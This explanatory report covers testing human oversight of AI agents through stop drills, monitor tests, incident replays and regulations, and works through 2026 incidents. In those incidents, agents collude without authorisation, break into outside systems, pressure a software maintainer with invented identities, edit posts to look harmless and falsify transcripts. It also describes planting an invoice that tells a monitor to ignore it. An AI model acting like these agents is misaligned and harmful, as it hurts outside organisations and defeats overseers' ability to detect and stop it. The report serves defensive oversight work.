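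The profile is useful because a tester can check its claims. It lists which actions the agents may take freely, which need approval and which are forbidden. For each consequential action, it records whether anyone can reverse it and who approves it. The tester can compare these entries with the permissions in the access system, try a forbidden action in a test account and phone the people who signed. Under the playbook, staff should also be able to use live records to reconstruct every consequential action from beginning to end, and a trace exercise tests whether they can.

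Each section has a completion test, but some tests require only that someone has defined or approved an entry. The section on purpose, for example, is complete once the organisation has formally approved a named owner. The playbook requires a new authorisation after incidents and when the agents' scope, tools, authority or level of risk changes, but it doesn't list a change of owner as a trigger. It does describe how to hand over tasks when an agent retires. The payment company could have had a complete, signed profile for the whole two months when nobody knew they were the owner, unless a scheduled review fell in that time.

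None of the completion tests covers notifying or compensating people outside the organisation, so the profile deals with authorisation and explanation better than with remedy. The World Economic Forum developed the profile from working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and describes it as an early contribution that will need revision. The payment company could adopt it with three additions: a requirement for new authorisation when the owner changes, a list of contacts with the date of the last trial notification, and the name of the person who can repay a supplier.

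## What incidents in 2026 show about oversight under real conditions

Incidents test the same arrangements as a readiness test, but nobody has chosen the fault or the time, prepared for it, or can call it off. Several incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to time at least some of the steps from detection to notification, although most of the accounts come from the organisations whose oversight was in question.

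### OpenAI's three weeks between alert and stop

The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, for which the company had switched off some safeguards. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

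The company's own timeline is in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent communicating with others and going online without permission | Detection |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it | Detection, assessment and decision |
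| 5 July | After an internal service fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it. They take it offline and revoke credentials | Partial stop |
| 7 July | The tests resume | Restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Harm |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raises another alert | Detection |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the tests | Stop |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face | Notification |
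| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it had overlooked | Confirmation |

Monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the breach, but the decision about how to respond was the weak step. In June, responders correctly identified the source of the activity and noticed that agents were leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff let the test continue. In July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the messages or see why they mattered.

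A tabletop exercise might have exposed both problems by asking on-call staff what they would do with such an alert and whom they would tell. Confidence in this judgement is moderate. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause or restart a test, which suggests that the rules were unclear before. But the exercise's designers would have had to imagine agents cooperating, and OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

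On 19 July, agents took control of more of OpenAI's systems in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. METR found that activity fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't establish. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and made it public on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

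The overlooked version of the model turned up six days after staff had reported that everything involving that model family was shut down. A stop drill would probably have revealed this weakness if the testers had counted running models by checking the computers themselves rather than a list kept by hand. Such a count doesn't require guessing how agents will behave.

The invented payment company has prepared for a fast fault, but the fault in this incident was slow. If the company's agents sent one payment in a thousand to the wrong account, it would lose about 17,000 euros a day and reach its loss limit in three and a half days. If it took 22 days to stop them, as long as OpenAI took after its June alert, it would lose about 380,000 euros. That is slightly more than the 360,000 euros it would have lost with the 30-minute stopping time in its first round of tests.

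### The UK institute's hour of containment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the other two in 1 of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts.

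The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and the evaluation team began its review within minutes and declared an incident. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Before publishing its report in August, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, about the incident and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted.

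Staff stopped everything an hour after the alert, which is a good result, especially since they did not yet know how far the problem went. But the alert came about three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI says its general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

A planted event would very probably have revealed this. A tester could have made an agent post a harmless message to an outside account that AISI owned, then waited to see whether anyone reacted. It is less certain that AISI would have changed its plans as a result. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

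Eurasia Review's description of the case as unauthorised activity followed by containment fits only the last hour. For the three days before that, the outcome depended on outsiders. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who also suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

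A reviewer needs the authority to refuse code and enough knowledge of the project to judge it without relying on the agent's account, and the maintainer had both. But one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code, and nobody had asked this maintainer to oversee AISI's agents. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, so anyone investigating a live incident should save copies of the evidence first.

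### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). According to TechRadar, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 outside systems.

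At least three months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the disclosure, though Anthropic may have detected the problem well before it published. This case is weaker evidence about people's reactions than the first two, because TechRadar's account is second-hand and the timeline is too coarse to separate the decision to stop from the stop itself.

The readiness test that would have helped is to try to reach an outside address from the test machine before each evaluation and confirm that the attempt fails. This judgement deserves more confidence than any other in this section, because the fault existed before any model acted and the check takes about a minute. The check could still have missed the fault if the tester had used a different machine, or if someone had changed the connection afterwards. Asking Anthropic and its partner separately who was responsible for cutting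 the connection might also have exposed the misunderstanding.

### The 84 days before Australia heard about Medicare

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data through the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. The chair of a parliamentary committee said this was too long, according to a news digest by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2026).

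The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell the government. A test of monitoring coverage is the right check for the first delay, and a trial notification for the second. The two delays are easier to separate in another Australian case. In June, an agent accessed bushfire data held by the state of New South Wales. OpenAI says it learned of this about three months later, on 29 September, and told the premier's office after a 48-hour review. A trial notification would therefore have revealed few problems.

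If the Medicare case followed the same pattern, comparing the monitor's records with independent network logs might have revealed the gap. This inference is low-confidence because it depends on when OpenAI first noticed the access. Other companies have had similar delays. TechRadar reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

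ASPI reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents by 26 September. A company that has tested its contact list with one message doesn't know whether it could handle a hundred notifications, each of which needs someone to establish what happened and answer questions.

Controls on the targeted systems sometimes worked. According to ASPI (2026), agents spent almost a week trying different ways to obtain Australian health data, but government investigations found no evidence that the agents had reached the national health statistics agency's non-public records.

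### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A few well-documented cases can't show how often oversight fails. In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to measure this using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. His May 2026 snapshot, taken before any of the cases above became public, contained 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

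In the October revision of the paper, nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. The other 632, or 52% of all the incidents, had no usable stop. In 506 of those 632, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to require its use. The revision therefore doesn't support Financial Express's report that roughly 80% of the incidents had "no usable stop". The newspaper also reported that the missing element was legal in four cases out of five, a figure that refers only to the 632 incidents without a usable stop.

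The result looks different for agents, which in this study include self-driving cars and robots. The table is calculated from the paper's totals and rates.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
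| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Among agentic systems, 30 of the 35 missing stops were technical, the reverse of the overall pattern. More often, people had a stop and didn't use it, which happened in 47 of the 82 incidents where nobody stopped the agent. This fits the events of 27 June at OpenAI and is a reason to test whether people will use a stop as well as whether it works. But only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots, so the study provides little evidence about agents that pay invoices.

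The coding is another reason for caution. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident without seeing each other's answers. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

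The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The models scored 0.46 on what had stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility. On feasibility, they agreed in about 60% of incidents, compared with the 41% or so expected by chance. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and judged those about agents and physical harm himself. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

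The large share of legal gaps also depends on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as legal gaps because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders, but he acknowledges that another reader might classify many of them as technical. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

The 80% also doesn't measure how often overseers fail. In one incident, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez coded this as no stop because the harm was already complete. The database is also less likely to include a system that someone stopped quietly before it did harm. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers made 209 of the 241 stops that did occur, and an automatic cut-off inside the system made only 32.

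### Replaying an incident

Replaying an incident tests whether the repaired controls would now catch it. TechRadar recommends doing this before switching an agent back on, even if the vendor promises that it has fixed the model. Staff take the sequence of events from records that the agents couldn't alter, copy it into a test system where no action can do harm, and run it at the original pace. They note when the first alert arrives, whether it comes before the first harm, and how long people then take to stop the activity.

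Staff can either replay the recorded actions or give the agents the same task again. Recorded actions are identical every time, so they are useful for comparing an old monitor with a new one, but they can't show how agents would respond to a new barrier. Running the agents again can show this, but they may take a different route or behave well, so staff need many runs.

OpenAI ran its current monitors on the behaviour recorded in July and built a new test of how often models compromise infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, it found that the harness and instructions it uses for customers could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's repairs, so this result is the company's own.

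Events in early July show how a successful replay could mislead. After agents had taken control of the internal service, OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. If staff had replayed June's activity that afternoon, the repairs would presumably have passed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet again, and in the following days they exploited previously unknown weaknesses.

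Staff should also replay altered versions of the incident, with a different account, a slower pace or a different starting point. They can keep one past incident secret from the people who design the monitor and use it only for the final test. The replay should include ordinary activity so staff can count false alarms.

An organisation that has never had an incident can base an exercise on another organisation's. The payment company could turn OpenAI's timeline into a series of messages, marked as an exercise and spread over three weeks. The first would be a minor alert with a plausible explanation, followed by an outage, a repair and finally a supplier's complaint. Different people would receive the messages during their normal work, and the auditor would record who passes them on and whether anyone connects them. The company's earlier exercise lasted a few minutes, which was too short to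 test this.

### Limits of incident evidence

Publicly reported incidents are a small selection of all cases. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and the article's author puts the true number above 80. ASPI cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, most with no known harm. Companies largely decide which cases to describe in detail, and they may prefer those they eventually handled well, which would make oversight look better than it is. Cases where someone stopped the agent at once attract little attention, which makes oversight look worse. Nobody can say which bias is larger.

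Independent investigators also depend on the company they investigate. OpenAI set the dates that METR's team could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR says no undisclosed redaction was important to its conclusions. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It also admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings. METR wants future investigations to look for root causes and check whether the planned fixes address them, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

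Evaluators and developers can disagree even when the evaluators have good access. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records, but an outsider can't check.

Most of the detailed cases also come from research systems with reduced safeguards and very hard tasks. In OpenAI's test, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A payment agent rarely faces tasks this hard, though an invoice that matches no order is a small version of the same problem. But Eurasia Review reports that several of the unintended actions that Anthropic described in October, all with minimal real-world impact, occurred during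 regular work.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts staff had dismissed that summer without harm. If there were hundreds, a rule to stop at every such alert would have halted much legitimate work.

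An organisation can correct for hindsight in its own reviews by showing colleagues who don't know what happened next the original alert, mixed with twenty harmless ones from the same month, and asking which alerts would justify a stop. If most pick the original alert, the warning was clear enough, and the organisation should ask why nobody acted on it. If they don't, the organisation needs a more informative alert or a lower threshold for stopping, and blaming the person on call would achieve nothing.

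## What official rules ask for, who runs the tests and how often

Some official rules on automated systems require a capability, such as being able to stop a system. Others require a document, such as a response plan. The rarest requirement is a demonstration, in which staff carry out the stop and record the result. A demonstration revealed the invented payment company's problem with queued payments, which its documents did not show.

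On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which recommends several demonstrations. The table compares it with two articles of the EU's AI Act and with the EU regulation that requires a kill function for automated trading.

| Text | Capability | Document | Demonstration |
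|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (providers of high-risk systems) | Overseers can monitor, override and stop the system | Instructions that describe the oversight measures, under Article 13 | None in this article |
| AI Act, Article 26 (organisations that use high-risk systems) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Logs, for at least six months | None |
| EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (firms that trade by algorithm) | Staff can cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | A yearly validation report | Yearly tests of business continuity arrangements |
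| US practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Operators can rapidly block, contain or terminate agents' activity | A control policy and a record of each decision to restart | Drills, tests of controls and monitors, and checks before a restart |

### The US practices of October 2026

The three agencies write "super intelligence" instead of the more common "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order requires US agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov. They use "super intelligence agent" to mean a generative model with software that gives it tools, so the practices apply to present-day agents. Townsend (2026) uses plainer language in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

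The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that, before agents start work, operators test their controls and red-team them, meaning that testers deliberately try to get past them. Both people and AI systems should take part, but AI systems should do so only where actions outside their instructions couldn't harm critical systems. The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, which is more than a stop drill covers.

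NIST, NSA and CISA want independent external auditors to assess an operator's protocols for control, monitoring and detection. Training runs, evaluations and deployments should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. One risk assessment can cover several runs, according to National Law Review. This saves work, but leaders should check that the assessment still applies. The UK AI Security Institute was slow to do this as models improved.

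Operators should also red-team their monitors and assume that the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on it. The payment company could test this by planting an invoice with a line instructing the monitor to ignore that invoice. The agencies also recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. So when the company's auditor switches off the monitor, the test should check whether the agents stop as well as whether anyone notices.

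Before restarting after an incident, operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk the organisation accepts.

The practices let the operator set the pass marks. The practice on drills sets no frequency, and the practice on stopping agents calls for a "rapid" response without setting a time limit. An organisation could claim to follow both after one easy drill that took an hour.

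The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they aren't legal guidance. National Law Review nevertheless expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This is a forecast by lawyers that no court has yet confirmed. The lawyers also suggest having counsel direct investigations where appropriate, so that the findings may stay confidential in court. A company that does this needs to make sure the engineers repairing the fault can still read the findings.

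### Deployers and people outside the organisation

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. TechRadar criticises this focus. About half of the roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

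The definition of a control incident also excludes actions that an attacker causes. If hidden text in an invoice led the payment agents to pay a criminal, the agencies would treat the agents as having followed instructions. The payment company should still include such cases in its drills, since the supervisor would have to stop the payments in the same way. TechRadar adds that the monitoring practices cover the model, harness, computer and network, but omit the identities and access tokens that deployed agents use to act. After an incident, the developer should revoke the credentials it controls, which leaves customers to find and revoke their own.

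The criticism is partly unfair. The agencies do ask operators to create channels through which outsiders can report incidents, and to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target. But the practices contain little guidance on what an affected outsider should do after receiving such a notice. That gap is real, even though TechRadar's author runs a security company that could sell help with it.

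### Other guidance, and what NIST plans

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which NSA lists under 30 April 2026, is a guide by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. National Law Review overlooks it when it calls the October document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents. The guide is for organisations that adopt agents, so the payment company would do better to start there and add the drills and restart checks from the October document.

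In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. In their workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) trace the work to the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for including AI failures in existing public and private sector incident response.

Participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, and that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several services. According to ExecutiveGov, they discussed running tabletop exercises on agent failures and basing containment on an agent's permissions. They also saw a need for audit rights in contracts, because vendors may hold records their customers need. The report records participants' views and imposes no duties.

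NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk. The second part would be more useful for testing oversight, since an agent can pay the wrong supplier without a security breach. NIST has set no deadlines. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition, replaced one from August 2012, so it makes sense for organisations to begin testing before the next one.

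### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

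Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk.

Neither article requires a deployer to run a practical test. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, using measures and thresholds set in advance. Such a test could show that a stop button works in the provider's laboratory, but not that the deployer's night supervisor has a login. A deployer might offer a training certificate and a job description as proof of competence and authority, but a recorded drill would be much better evidence.

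These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Once the EU has officially recognised a standard, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so neither article would probably apply to the payment company even after those dates.

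### State and federal measures in the United States

California's September 2026 order pairs emergency shutoffs with independent verification, so it comes closer than the two EU articles to requiring a demonstration. How much the verification shows depends on what verifiers have to do. If they only read the design documents, they can confirm that someone planned a shutoff, but they would have to watch a stop to learn what continues afterwards. The same question arises under Illinois's audit law, because an auditor can examine either a procedure or how it is carried out.

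The kill-switch bills in Congress would require the ability to shut AI systems down. Other bills cover what happens after an incident. One in the Senate would make large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Another, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in September, would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks, ExecutiveGov reports. The board would have no regulatory powers, but other organisations could use its findings to create realistic scenarios for their drills.

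### Who should run the tests

The people who operate the agents know them best but have the most to lose from a bad test result. Outsiders have less to lose but know the agents less well, and internal auditors are in between on both.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Immediate and nearly complete | Low, because it judges its own work | Knows the system, but may forget the same service in the design and in the test | Low |
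| Internal audit | Broad, if senior managers insist on it | Moderate, because it has the same employer | Knows records and controls, but may need help with agents | Moderate |
| Outsiders | Whatever the contract allows | Highest, although the organisation usually pays them | Have seen failures elsewhere, but must learn this system | High, including the work of supervising their access |

OpenAI's experience supports using more than one kind of tester. Its staff found the cause of a large monitoring gap before METR and Redwood arrived. The two reviewers examined questions that staff had less reason to ask, such as whether agents could disable the monitoring.

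Outsiders can also notice problems in the organisation that staff have grown used to. After assessing the security of two organisations, in work unrelated to AI, CISA recommended removing the internal silos and administrative friction that slow detection. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA considered processes, communication and structure as important as tools for catching a breach early.

Financial regulation combines testers in two ways. Under the EU's rules for automated trading, a firm's risk managers write the yearly validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires some of them to have testers imitate real attackers on live systems, normally at least every three years. The largest banks must always hire outside testers, while other firms may use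 their own but must hire outsiders for every third test.

The payment company could have its operating team run the frequent technical checks and its auditor run the unannounced tests. Once a year, an outsider would choose one test and repeat it without seeing the earlier results. If the outsider measured a stopping time of 12 minutes where the auditor had measured 5, the company would learn that its agents may take longer to stop than it thought and that its own tests may be unreliable.

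The outside tester should choose the time and scenario of the test, and report to the board instead of the head of purchasing. A firm too small to have an auditor could exchange testers with another firm, as long as neither gives the other working credentials for its bank account.

### How often to test

A stop arrangement can break without anyone noticing, for instance when a password expires, and stays broken until somebody tries it. Engineers have the same problem with fire pumps. If such faults occur at random, on average λ times a year, and the company tests every T years and repairs what it finds at once, the arrangement is broken for this share of the time:

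1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT/2, because a fault waits on average half an interval for the next test.

Suppose that the payment company's stop breaks once a year on average, and that its agents start paying wrongly once every two years. The company loses 60,000 euros per incident if the stop works and 360,000 if it is broken, as in its first round of tests. A broken stop adds 300,000 euros to an incident, or an average of 150,000 a year if the stop were always broken. If a drill costs 2,000 euros in staff time and delayed work, the yearly costs are as follows.

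| Time between drills | Share of time broken | Expected extra loss | Cost of drills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 55,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 57,000 euros |
| 3 months | 12% | 17,000 euros | 8,000 euros | 25,000 euros |
| 2 months | 8% | 12,000 euros | 12,000 euros | 24,000 euros |
| 1 month | 4% | 6,000 euros | 24,000 euros | 30,000 euros |
| 1 week | 1% | 1,000 euros | 104,000 euros | 105,000 euros |

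A drill every two months is cheapest, but one every three months costs almost the same. The company therefore doesn't need precise estimates to see that a yearly drill is too rare and a weekly one wasteful. The calculation assumes that a drill finds every fault and that whatever makes the payments go wrong doesn't also break the stop. If one careless update could cause both failures, the company should test more often.

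Before launch, the company should complete all the tests below, first in a test copy and then with a few live agents at low speed. Senior managers should see the measured stopping time before they approve the launch. The intervals that follow are a proposal for this company, based on how quickly each test's result goes out of date and what the test costs, since cheaper tests can be more frequent.

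| Test | Interval after launch | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planted event that must reach the on-call phone | Every hour, automatically | The monitor can fail at any moment, and the test costs almost nothing |
| Login with the emergency account | Monthly, for each supervisor | Access expires and people forget the steps |
| Planted errors for reviewers | Continuously, at a low rate | People miss more errors when errors are rare |
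| Stop drill | Every two to three months, at least once a year at night | New services can escape the stop |
| Trace exercise and trial notification | Every three months | Owners and contacts change jobs |
| Tabletop exercise | Every six months | People forget who decides, and their assumptions drift apart |
| Outside test | Yearly | The company's own testers may share a blind spot |

### Retesting after a change

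Many faults come from changes, so the company should test after a change instead of waiting for the next scheduled date. It can't repeat every test after every code edit, but it can start with the tests that the change is most likely to affect.

| Change | Tests to repeat first | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Monitoring and reviewer tests | The model makes unfamiliar errors, or is strong enough to get past the old monitor |
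| New permissions or tools | Stop drill | The agents can start work that the stop doesn't reach |
| New supervisor or owner | Emergency login and tabletop exercise | The person lacks access, or believes that someone else decides |
| New vendor | Stop drill, log comparison and trial notification | Payments continue at the vendor, or nobody there answers |

A new permission may also change the loss limit calculation. If the agents could pay 4,000 euros at a time instead of 2,000, the company would have 2.5 minutes to stop them instead of 5. A drill that took 4 minutes would no longer pass.

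The vendor may replace the model without telling its customers. The company can require notice in the contract, and it can have the harness record the model's version every day and alert the auditor when the version changes. The regular tests are still needed to catch unreported changes and small changes that add up.

### What a failed test should trigger

The company should decide on the consequences before a test, because after a failure the people responsible will have reasons to call it a fluke. The inequality from the beginning gives a simple rule, in which the highest safe speed is

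60,000 / (2,000 × stopping time in minutes) payments a minute.

With the 30 minutes measured in the first round, the agents may release one payment a minute instead of six. If repairs cut the time to 10 minutes, they may release three a minute. If nobody can stop the payments during the drill, the agents should release none, but they can still read invoices and match them with orders.

The harness should apply the lower limit as soon as the auditor enters the result. At one payment a minute, the agents would handle 1,440 payments a day instead of the usual 8,640. That drop gives the head of purchasing a strong reason to pay for repairs, but also a reason to dispute the result, so someone else should run the test and enter the figures.

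Some failures also mean that earlier work needs checking. If a monitor stops catching altered bank details, wrong payments may have gone out at any time since its last successful test. If that test was three months ago, staff could have about 780,000 payments to review. They can search all of them automatically for changes of bank account and check a sample by hand.

The company then names someone to repair the fault and sets a deadline. A different person should run the retest and change a condition, such as the hour or the service, because the repair may work only for the case that failed. Senior managers may accept the risk temporarily, but they should sign for it and set an end date, after which the lower limit returns.

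An overdue test should have the same consequence as a failed one, because otherwise a manager worried about failing could postpone it. A near-miss should also trigger a retest. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might try to change a supplier's bank details and fail only because the bank's website was down.

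### Why predictable tests lose value

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that fully switched on the pollution controls only when it detected an official emissions test, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted more on the road. A stop drill that always takes place on the first Tuesday of the quarter can give a similarly misleading result, even if staff don't mean to cheat, because they know when to prepare.

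The company can choose drill dates at random. If a program gives each day a 1 in 90 chance of a drill, drills will average about one every three months, and staff can't use the date of the last drill to predict the next. Long gaps are possible, though, and any given 180-day period has about a 13% chance of having no drill. The auditor can set a maximum gap and keep it secret. The person who can call off the test still has to know about each drill.

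Scenarios also become less useful with repetition, because after three drills with a duplicate invoice, staff may start looking for one. The auditor should keep some scenarios in reserve and compare response times on familiar and new ones. If the supervisor needs 4 minutes for a familiar scenario and 11 for a new one, the company should set the agents' speed based on the 11 minutes.

Repeating the same scenario on announced dates is still a good way for supervisors to learn. Those who have stopped the agents ten times will probably make fewer mistakes with the controls. The company should record these sessions as training and leave the stopping times out of its test results.
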